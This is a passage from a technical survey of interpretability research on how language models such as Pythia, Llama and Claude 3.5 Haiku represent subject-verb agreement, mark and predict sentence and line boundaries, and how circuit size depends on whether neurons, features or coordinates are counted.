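After the swap, the model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is" following "The guard near the doctors". With the circuit ablated, it still gives the correct form a slightly higher probability, so some information about the subject must reach the output another way.

To see how many useful neurons they had missed, Yao and colleagues repeated both tests with the same head and all the neurons in the relevant layers, about 6,000 times as many as the circuit had. This gave 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency, each only five points higher. They also left the circuit as it was and gave all the other neurons in those layers values from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54.

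Most of the circuit's score comes from its attention head, L13 H7, which reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency by itself. Adding the 18 neurons raises these figures by 11 and 15 points. Because the intervention already replaces the head's entire output, the increase must come from the late neurons or from other routes, not from anything the plural detectors send through the head. The evidence that the detectors feed the head comes instead from the routing experiments, in which blocking the head removed part of a neuron's effect.

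The detectors also look less dominant when tested without the head. When Yao and colleagues added subject neurons in order of their RelP scores, they needed about 31 to reach 50% on both measures, so the ten in the circuit would probably fall short. Eighteen neurons and one head are therefore a fair description of a main route, but the count is little evidence of how many neurons help represent the subject's number.

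### Other sentences and the problem with adverbs

The circuit also controls agreement in sentences that played no part in the search.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
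| Nothing between subject and verb | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | "The guard near the doctors often" | Not reported | 42% |

Sufficiency changed little with new words, at 82% for new subject nouns and 85% for new verb pairs such as "runs" and "run". The components also use the number signal similarly across most constructions. For example, activations from sentences with a relative clause changed the verb after a prepositional phrase with a sufficiency of at least 95%.

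Sentences like "The guard" are a partial exception. Their activations reached only 53–59% sufficiency in the longer constructions, although the reverse transfer worked well. Here the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position, so grammatical number does not have to move to another position. This result fits the different pattern that Finlayson and colleagues found for adjacent subjects, but it also shows that the two cases share components.

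The adverb result is a much clearer failure. Swapping the circuit reduced the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still favoured the original verb form. Changing the subject would have brought the gap to −3.87. Adverbs don't make agreement harder for the model itself, since its gap was slightly larger with an adverb than without one. In GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues also found stronger preferences for the right form after adverbs, perhaps because an adverb indicates that a verb is coming.

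Pythia-1B must therefore use other components when an adverb comes before the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight late neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase, while the detectors and the head could still be working as usual. They have not tested this, and the Wikipedia examples don't help because hardly any of the 80 openings have an adverb just before the verb. For the same reason, the good result on natural text doesn't show that the circuit covers ordinary English as a whole.

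### Choices made by hand and signals left out

Yao and colleagues assembled the circuit partly by judgement. They chose one head because it was clearly the most important. They combined neurons that had high RelP scores with some that wrote strongly along the number directions they had found with distributed alignment search, which gave 21 candidates. They then dropped the three whose removal had the least effect, but kept strong neurons that worked against agreement because they wanted to describe the model rather than get the highest score.

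They say that a smaller or better circuit may exist. The selection was not arbitrary, though, since all 18 neurons are among the top 35 in both the RelP ranking and a ranking by integrated gradients. Another team making different reasonable choices would probably find many of the same neurons but might stop at 12 or 40.

Some of the number signal travels outside the circuit. A second head, L15 H2, scores about 14% by itself. Neurons at the preposition also matter, and L13 H7 reads from that position as well as from the subject. When Yao and colleagues restricted the swap to one position at a time, the head's input from the subject had an effect of 0.38 and its input from the preposition had an effect of 0.18. So some information about "guard" first moves to "near", where L13 H7 reads it. The circuit includes the head's final output but not the components that bring the number to the preposition.

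### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers saved the models at many points during training, so Yao and colleagues could look for the mechanism at each stage. They studied Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. Agreement appeared early in all of them. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got both sentences right in 99.0% of minimal pairs.

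The components behind this behaviour kept changing long afterwards. The second column of the table gives the estimated number of subject neurons, taken in order of RelP score, that together reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. The other columns give the lower of each head's two scores.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head L15 H7 | Head L15 H2 | Head L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
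| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The number of neurons fell steeply until about step 18,000 and then rose a little. The later sets consist mostly of neurons from the earlier ones. For example, 29 of the 31 neurons at the end were among the 41 at step 50,000. The model therefore seems to keep using some of the same neurons for the task rather than adding new ones.

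More surprisingly, L13 H7 contributed almost nothing when the model first learned agreement, but by the end of training it had replaced L15 H7 as the main carrier. Early in training, the important neurons at the subject acted through L15 H7. Many then acted through both heads for a while, and by the end most acted through L13 H7. Testing only the model's answers would have revealed almost none of this change.

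The runs of Pythia-410M mostly followed the same course but varied considerably. In the eight runs without serious training problems, the number of subject neurons needed started between 345 and 766 and ended between 6 and 58. In two of these eight runs, the number rose clearly late in training, from 23 to 48 and from 24 to 58. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, sometimes to an earlier layer and sometimes to a later one. No run had the same top three heads at the end as at step 2,000.

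In the other two runs, the training loss spiked at about the same time as the number of neurons jumped. In one, the count was 12 before the spike and 30 at the end of training, with no neurons in common. In the other, the count rose from 35 to 255. That model also lost much of its ability to do agreement and had to relearn it, and training ended before the new circuit could shrink. These runs suggest that a model relearning agreement again starts with a large set of neurons.

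Yao and colleagues compare this history to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a smaller, more general one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Pythia-1B could already handle many combinations of nouns at step 2,000, so its early circuit was probably not a list of memorised sentences. They propose instead that the early circuit forms from features that happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They leave open why training would keep reorganising a mechanism that already works.

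Tigges and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied agreement in Pythia models as one of four tasks. Yao and colleagues summarise their finding as the algorithm staying the same through training while the circuit's size and components could change. Tigges and colleagues analysed whole MLP blocks and heads, so they could not see neurons drop out within a block. The two studies are compatible if "the same algorithm" means detecting the number, carrying it to the verb and raising the right logits. At the level of individual heads, however, Pythia-1B ended up with a different mechanism from the one it first learned.

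### The singular as the default

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same process in the much smaller Pythia-70M using features from sparse autoencoders. They swapped feature values between sentences with singular and plural subjects and measured how much this changed the model's preference across 367 pairs of verb forms. Using many verbs matters because a feature that affects only "is" and "are" may have more to do with tense than with number.

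The researchers expected to find features for singular nouns as well as plural ones. In three of their four sets of sentences, every noun feature that passed their tests was higher for plural nouns. Singular noun features appeared only in the fourth set, which contained the longest sentences. Similarly, in the most important step at the verb, one feature promotes singular forms such as "is" and "says" by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. Other features promote plural verbs, including one that raises the logit of French "sont", but they mattered less.

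The plural detectors in Pythia-1B fit this account well, since they are nearly inactive on singular nouns. The late neurons are harder to compare. Three of the eight are active after singular subjects, which could mean that they respond to a singular signal or that they are active until a plural signal turns them off. The published averages don't distinguish these possibilities.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the subject's grammatical number can reach the verb by a short or a long route. On the short route, an attention head copies it directly from the subject to the last word before the verb. On the long route, it first moves to the word right after the subject, such as "that" in "The dogs that the woman sees", and from there to the last word before the verb. Neither route is necessary when the verb directly follows its subject.

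In part of the long route, a feature for singular subjects suppresses a feature that promotes plural verbs. A plural noun suppresses the singular-subject feature, which allows the plural-verb feature to become active. Pythia-1B may have a similar route, because L13 H7 reads part of the subject's number from the preposition right after the subject.

Yao and colleagues found one dominant head and 18 neurons in a model with about a billion weights, while Solinsky and Pakhomov found many features and two routes in one with about 70 million. Neither paper compares its results with the other's, and these counts don't show that the larger model has a simpler mechanism, because the papers count different things. They also had different aims. Solinsky and Pakhomov set out to map every important feature, whereas Yao and colleagues removed components to isolate one route. Solinsky and Pakhomov also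 think their autoencoders probably split some features that should have been one, since several had almost identical connections.

The evidence for a singular default in larger models is more limited. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined only the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found one dominant feature for plural nouns in each. In Gemma, lowering this feature to its singular value moved the verb preference 47–110% of the way to singular, while raising it moved the preference only 25–37% of the way to plural. In Llama, raising the feature had the larger effect, so the imbalance that suggested a singular default in Pythia-70M does not hold there.

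Earlier studies had suggested the opposite default. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium preferred the right verb form more strongly after plural subjects in every construction, and proposed that plural verbs might be the default. Lakretz and colleagues similarly suggested that their LSTM had more difficulty with singular subjects because a plural form like "greet" is also the infinitive and so is more common than "greets".

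However, a strong preference for "greet" after "boys" doesn't show which verb form the model would use without information about number. Removing the plural signal tests this more directly, and it made Pythia-70M produce a singular verb. The Pythia models also preferred singular verbs after every subject early in training, before they had learned agreement. Other model families may have a different default, and no one has run the same test on GPT-2.

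### Why other nouns cause mistakes

Agreement attraction is the tendency to make the verb agree with a noun other than its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are". People make these mistakes too, in speech and writing. In the LSTM, they seem to happen because the two number units, which keep the subject's number, conflict with the many other units that reflect the most recent noun.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a different source of interference in Pythia-70M, where the distracting noun comes before the subject. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the model also has to retain the number of "lawyers" for the main verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov write that the model "sprays and prays" the plural information instead of saving it for the right moment. In sentences such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", the plural-verb feature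 from the long route is active on every word after "birds".

This works well for the main verb, because the information is available wherever that verb appears. But at "minister", the plural feature from "lawyers" interferes with predicting the singular verb that should come next. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at that position, much of the interference disappeared.

The same account explains why a singular noun outside the clause, as in "The lawyer that the ministers", interferes less with the verb inside it. The model has only a weak singular signal to spread. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium. A plural noun outside the clause greatly weakened the preference for the correct singular verb inside it, while a singular noun outside had only a slight effect. Studies of human speakers have also found that plural nouns cause stronger attraction, but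 people and models may make the mistake for different reasons.

It is less clear why transformers make errors when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and its remaining mistakes were on sentences with an attractor. The median for the Pythia-410M runs fell from 96.9% to 91.7%. Yao and colleagues describe the decline as somewhat mysterious. The circuits shrank and began using different heads over the same period, so the smaller circuits may be more vulnerable to attractors, but no experiment has tested whether one change caused the other.

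## Marking, using and predicting sentence boundaries

Before a full stop appears, a language model has to predict that the sentence can end. Once the full stop is in the text, components can detect it as a boundary, and attention heads can later read information that earlier layers stored at its position. The evidence is best for detection and storage, so researchers know less about what makes a model end a sentence than about where it attends afterwards.

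### Attention to boundaries that have passed

The most detailed account of boundary detection comes from the four-layer, 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided into subcomponents. Two subcomponents in the attention weights of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) work as a pair: 1.attn.q:316, in the matrix that produces queries, and 1.attn.k:119, in the matrix that produces keys.

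A head's attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Because each matrix is a sum of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $d$. Leaving out the small remainders and a constant scaling factor,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,d} (\vec{V}_c \cdot x_i)\,(\vec{V}_d \cdot x_j)\;S_{cd}(i - j)$$

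The first two factors are the activations of the two subcomponents at their positions. The third is a number for each head, fixed by the weights and the distance between the positions. A pair adds much to the score only if all three factors are large.

Subcomponent q:316 is active almost everywhere, so the contribution of this pair depends on k:119 and on distance. Subcomponent k:119 is active on full stops, commas, brackets, newlines, the dollar signs around formulas and the token that ends a document, but also on common words such as "the" and "and". It is causally important on 16% of tokens. Sentences in most prose end far less often, so k:119 does not specifically detect sentence boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues use the broader term "syntax boundary", and Goodfire, where half of them work, calls the behaviour "syntax-boundary routing" in its *Paper Summary*.

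The two subcomponents interact more strongly at longer distances, so a full stop may get little attention from this pair when it is very close to the current position and more when it is further back. Nearly every head in the layer shows some version of this pattern, over different ranges. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only weakly to very recent ones. Head 1 mainly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. Head 3 seems to respond to a smaller set of boundary tokens, usually nearby. Studying any single head here would miss most of the behaviour, whereas in Pythia-1B one head carried most of the number signal for agreement.

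It is less clear how this attention helps the model's predictions. The causal importance of k:119 doesn't show which predictions depend on it. Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. However, q:316 also pairs with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to the previous token, so this ablation doesn't isolate the boundary behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may use the information to close brackets, to continue a list in the right format or to keep track of whether it is inside a quotation. They present this as a guess, since testing it would require tracing the information into later layers. They find that the heads read from rather different parts of the residual stream at boundary tokens, which suggests that the heads are not all retrieving the same information.

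### What a boundary position stores

If later tokens attend to punctuation, the model may be storing a summary of the preceding text there. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found early causal evidence of this. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories. In one, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous".

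Several heads attended mostly to the comma after "John loves parties" rather than to "loves". To test whether the comma held a summary of the words before it, Tigges and colleagues replaced what the heads read from it with values from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend to other words instead. Changing whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Changing only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as changing only the words before them (38%).

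The full stops mattered more, relative to the phrases, when more text followed them. In a version with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens and to 1.15 with 22.

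They also tested natural film reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly. Deleting the direction for positive or negative sentiment at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Deleting it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of that drop, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that Pythia-2.8B stores sentiment at commas, many of which fall mid-sentence. The same study found that GPT-2 Small collected sentiment at the noun "movie", so this kind of summary doesn't require punctuation.

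Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, looked for stored context more generally. They combined one token's activations from all layers into a single vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A low score means that the token's activations contain a lot of information about the words before it. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. Like a probe, this method shows what another network can recover from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses.

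Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted punctuation from the input of two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong contains long, distracting texts with a few facts hidden in them. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and, for comparison, the loss from deleting common function words ("stop words").

| Model | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stop words | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stop words |
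|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The larger losses on long texts fit the idea that punctuation stores context. But deleting a full stop also removes a clue to the text's structure and makes the input unlike ordinary writing, so the model could do worse even if it stored no context there.

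Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing activations instead of the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test whether the activations at full stops and question marks were necessary, they set them to zero in each layer. To test whether they were sufficient, they kept only those activations and set all the others to zero.

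Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Part of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The question mark ends the prompt, so if GPT-2 gives its answer from that position, the late layers have to bring the relevant information there whatever the token is.

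The full stops are more informative. In GPT-2 they were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, just over 20% of answers fitted the other prompt in the first layers, rising sharply to about 60% at layer 4 before falling again. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the replacement had little effect in Gemma. In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the sentence itself had much less effect by layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the first few layers move information from the sentence to its full stop.

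One result calls for caution about the zeroing experiments. GPT-2 still answered correctly when the researchers zeroed every activation in layer 4 except the question mark's. But accuracy was low when they zeroed only the full stops, which left the question mark intact. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark's information. But zero is not a normal value for these activations, so the model may also be reacting to an input it would never otherwise receive.

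*SepLLM* (2024) builds the storage role into a model by letting each token attend only to the first tokens of the text, its near neighbours and separators such as commas and full stops. A model trained from the start under this restriction has to condense each segment into its separator. Such a model is good evidence that transformers can learn to store summaries in separators, but weak evidence that ordinary models do so to the same extent.

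### Storage or attention sink

A head may also attend to full stops because it has no useful information to retrieve. Its attention weights must add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even then. Models often put it on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. The sink is usually the first token of a text.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), full stops and newlines can become sinks in a similar way to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it. In several early-layer heads, full stops and newlines also attend almost entirely to themselves. A full stop that does this gathers little from its sentence through that head. The self-attention that Bushnaq and colleagues found in head 1 could be an example, though they don't interpret it this way.

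*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supports only part of this account. In its measurements, boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words. However, they lacked the massive activations (extremely large values in a few dimensions) typical of the first token. The median value in those dimensions was 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content words. The boundary tokens also did not split into one group with large values and another without.

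Punctuation can also both store information and act as a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) counts punctuation among the local sinks but notes that it often gathers information from the tokens before it. Tigges and colleagues' experiment shows that the commas in their stories were more than sinks, because changing what the heads read from a pure sink would have made little difference. No similar experiment exists for q:316 and k:119, so some of their attention to boundaries may fetch nothing useful.

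### What makes a model predict a full stop

To show that a component helps predict the end of a sentence, researchers have to change the component before the sentence ends and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to end the sentence there.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, compared the probabilities that Pythia-70M gave to a full stop and to "was" after ambiguous openings such as "The guitarist knew the song". The sentence can end there if "the song" is the object of "knew", but a verb has to follow if it is the subject of a new clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". The model slightly favoured "was" after these openings. It correctly gave more weight to the full stop after "wrote the song" and more to "was" after "said the song".

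Hanna and Mueller traced this preference to 155 features from sparse autoencoders. Most were in early layers and responded to particular words, including "the", which is irrelevant to whether the sentence can end. Some features in later layers responded to subjects or objects. At "song", the researchers switched off the features for subjects and for verbs that introduce a clause, and set the features for objects to a high value. The model then preferred the full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

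This suggests that Pythia-70M uses information about grammatical roles to decide whether a sentence can end. But the object features detect the role of a noun, and the experiment doesn't show whether they raise the logit of the full stop directly. Hanna and Mueller measured the difference between two probabilities, so making "was" less likely would also count as success. They set the object features to 2.0, whereas the average activations of the relevant feature groups were between 0.27 and 0.41. The 155 features together reproduced only about 20% of the model's preference, so most of the mechanism remains unidentified.

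A related experiment looked at where a clause ends within a sentence. After the words "After the politician signed the bill", a comma can come next if the politician signed the bill, or "was" can come next if "the bill" begins the main clause. One feature in layer 4 was active at points where a subordinate clause could end, before the model had seen the next token. This feature is probably the closest match so far to a component that marks a clause as possibly complete. Hanna and Mueller reversed the model's preference for a comma by changing such features together with those for subjects and objects, so the result doesn't show how much the end-of-clause features contribute by themselves.

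The most direct evidence for components that end a stretch of text comes from rhyming couplets. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for end-of-line features in Qwen-3 models. They required that, in at least seven of the ten texts that activated a feature most, the feature activate just before a token containing a newline, which may also contain a full stop.

When the model was given a first line and two tokens of the second, multiplying these features by five made the second line end much earlier than usual. Setting them to minus five times their normal values after a complete second line made the model keep writing and produce very long lines. The features therefore influence when a line ends, but a line of verse can end in the middle of a sentence. The negative values are also outside the features' normal range, which never goes below zero.

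Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the same features at the end of the *first* line. All but the smallest model then rhymed less than 20% of the time, on couplets where they had previously always rhymed, though the text remained fluent. Hanna and Ameisen think the features help attention heads find the first line's rhyme later on. If so, the same component can both predict a boundary and mark its position for later use.

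There is much less evidence about components that predict sentence ends than about those for articles or agreement. Researchers have identified a neuron whose output weights promote " an" and a circuit that accounts for most of Pythia-1B's preference for the right verb form, but no one seems to have published an equally well-tested component that predicts the full stop. The end-of-text token, which closes a whole document, appears to have received even less attention. Subcomponent k:119 is active on that token, so it detects document ends rather than predicting them.

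### Line breaks that depend on character counts

A newline can also be unrelated to grammar. In many documents, text has a fixed maximum line width, and each line ends at the last word that fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

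In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters, and the model writes the word. The grammar is the same in both cases, and no sentence or clause ends after "called".

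The model has to decide when to break a line using tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. Gurnee and colleagues found features for the length of the current line and for the width of earlier lines. Several attention heads compare the two to estimate how many characters remain. The model combines this estimate with features for the word it expects next. If the word is too long to fit, features that promote a newline become active. Like the choice of "an" before "accountant", the decision depends on a word the model has not yet written.

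Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Together they trace a curve in the activations, most of which lies in only six dimensions. Deleting these dimensions in an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. The researchers also changed the count directly. Writing $\mu_c$ for the average activation at a count of $c$ characters, they used

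$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The evidence for this mechanism is much better than for any that predicts the end of a sentence. Character counts are probably easier to study, because researchers can calculate the correct count at every token and change it in small steps. It is harder to measure whether a clause is complete. A component that promotes newlines may not predict sentence ends, because line breaks like these can fall mid-sentence, even if many newlines in ordinary text follow a full stop.

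### "Dr.", "3.5" and full stops inside quotations

Abbreviations can test whether a component responds to sentence boundaries or only to full stops. "We waited for Dr." and "We waited for him." may end in the same token, but usually only the second is a complete sentence. A component that responds only to the token will treat them alike. Subcomponent k:119 is in the model's second layer, so a head in the first layer could already have copied "Dr" to the position of the full stop, which would let the model distinguish the two cases. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

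Feature labels cannot replace this test. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight sparse-autoencoder features with labels for sentence-final punctuation or sentence boundaries. One label also covers bullet points, another includes colons, and a third mentions full stops before phrases such as "This is because". If the labels are accurate, these features should be inactive on the full stop in "Dr." However, a feature for all full stops would have similar top examples, since most full stops in prose end sentences. The reasoning problems in Chauhan and colleagues' examples have the same limitation, because every full stop in them ends a sentence.

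Decimals are harder because the text before the full stop may not show whether the sentence has ended. After "The answer is 3." the next token may be "5" or the start of a new sentence. A decoder-only model can't revise its activations at the full stop after reading the next token, so any component active there can represent only how likely a boundary is. A later token can still resolve the ambiguity, which suggests looking for boundary detectors on the first word of the new sentence as well as on the punctuation.

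A full stop that ends a quoted sentence usually ends the outer sentence too, but not always. In "He left a note saying 'Back at noon.'" it ends both. In "The note saying 'Back at noon.' was still there", it ends only the quoted sentence, and the outer sentence still needs its verb. A component that predicts what follows the closing quotation mark has to keep track of the outer clause, much as the agreement circuit keeps track of the subject's number across a relative clause. Patching between such sentences could show whether the model has a component for this, and whether the same component determines if a sentence can end after "The keys to the cabinet".

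## How the number of components depends on the unit of analysis

Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head, and a single direction carries nearly all of the head's contribution. Other researchers studying similar sentences have found fewer than 100 components, about 200, or about 1,500. They used different models, but they also counted different units, selected them in different ways, and aimed to explain different amounts of the behaviour.

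### Features, neurons and coordinates

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For each feature, they estimated how much the choice of verb would change if the feature took its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The circuit consists of every feature whose effect is above a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

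To measure how much a circuit $C$ explains, they set everything outside it to its average and recorded $m$, the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with everything set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the circuit to its average and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. If $m(\varnothing)$ is close to zero, completeness is one minus Yao and colleagues' necessity, and their circuit's 78% corresponds to about 0.22. Their sufficiency score has no equivalent here, because it comes from swapping the circuit's values rather than running the circuit alone.

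Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's preference for the right verb, averaged over four sentence patterns. When they repeated the search with neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Ablating a few components of the feature circuits removed the preference, but with neurons they had to ablate hundreds.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they study, such as the 512 numbers that an MLP block in Pythia-70M adds to the residual stream, rather than for a unit in the block's hidden layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that this choice made neurons look much worse than they are. An MLP neuron's output weights are usually non-zero in nearly every coordinate, so in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, one neuron's contribution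 is spread over thousands of them. The activation function also acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages useful patterns to align with single neurons during training. No comparable operation acts on the output coordinates.

The paper tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with the same four sentence patterns. Counting hidden neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of features. The remaining difference came from using integrated gradients for the ranking. With RelP instead, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences, and neurons did as well as features.

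Changing the ranking method seems to matter less for features. In Llama, RelP slightly improved circuits made from MLP output features but not those made from residual stream features. This fits Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' result that the two methods did about equally well on features in Pythia-70M.

### Which counts are comparable

| Study | Model | What it counts | Size | Behaviour explained |
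|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Features and error terms | Under 100 | More than half |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Coordinates of layer outputs | About 1,500 | Half |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons | About 200 | Nearly all |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | MLP neurons and heads | 18 and 1 | 78% necessity, 83% sufficiency |

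The first two rows come from the same model, sentences and tests, so we can compare them directly, apart from the error terms. An error term is the part of an activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, here 1–15% of the variance. Each one is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one component. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and they also report results without error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely reduced the highest faithfulness a circuit could reach, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs had a smaller effect.

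The comparison between neurons and features in Llama is also fair, because it uses one model and one set of sentences. But the 200 neurons in Llama and the 18 in Pythia-1B are not estimates of the same quantity. The Llama circuits contain no attention heads, whereas most of the Pythia-1B circuit's score comes from its attention head. The Llama circuits are also meant to account for nearly all of the behaviour, while Yao and colleagues set out to isolate one main route. In both Llama and Pythia-70M, a unit that matters at two positions in the sentence is counted twice.

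Marks and colleagues also scored their circuits only from layer 2 upwards, because components in the first two layers mostly respond to particular words. A component for "guards", for example, does nothing in a test sentence about "athletes". This is sensible for testing a circuit on new nouns, but it leaves out the layers where a mechanism made of separate cases would have most of its components.

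The number of components depends on the threshold as much as on the unit. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, which left 86 features and error terms. The labels describe a plausible mechanism in which some features detect the subject's number, others detect the beginning of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and a third group promotes singular or plural verbs. The circuit is easy to understand, but its faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

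A circuit looks much larger when its connections are counted rather than its neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed connections between them. Keeping faithfulness above 80% took roughly 100,000 connections. A circuit with only a few hundred neurons may therefore not be a simple mechanism.

### How one plural feature becomes twenty

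The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which is the full set of features it can use. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

Suppose a model marks plural nouns with a direction $p$, nouns for people with $h$ and nouns for vehicles with $v$. All three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The activation is $p + h$ at "boys", $p + v$ at "cars" and $h$ at "boy". An autoencoder with the features $p$, $h$ and $v$ can reconstruct all of these exactly. On "boys" it uses two features, each with an activation of 1.

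A larger dictionary can include a feature for plural people, with the direction $(p + h)/\sqrt{2}$. This feature reconstructs "boys" by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training penalises either the number of active features or the sum of their activations. The plural-people feature lowers either penalty, because one feature is active instead of two and the activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2.

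The saving requires more features in total, because "boy" and "car" still need $h$ and $v$. With 20 noun classes, the broad solution takes 21 features and the split one takes 40. The split is therefore attractive only when the dictionary has room for the extra features. When the split occurs, the number of features for plural subjects goes from 1 to 20, although the language model is the same.

A researcher using the small dictionary would report a general plural detector, while one using the large dictionary might conclude that the model learned number separately for people, vehicles and other categories. If all the test sentences were about people, the researcher using the large dictionary would find only the feature for plural people. Ablating it would disrupt agreement in every test sentence, so the narrow feature would look general.

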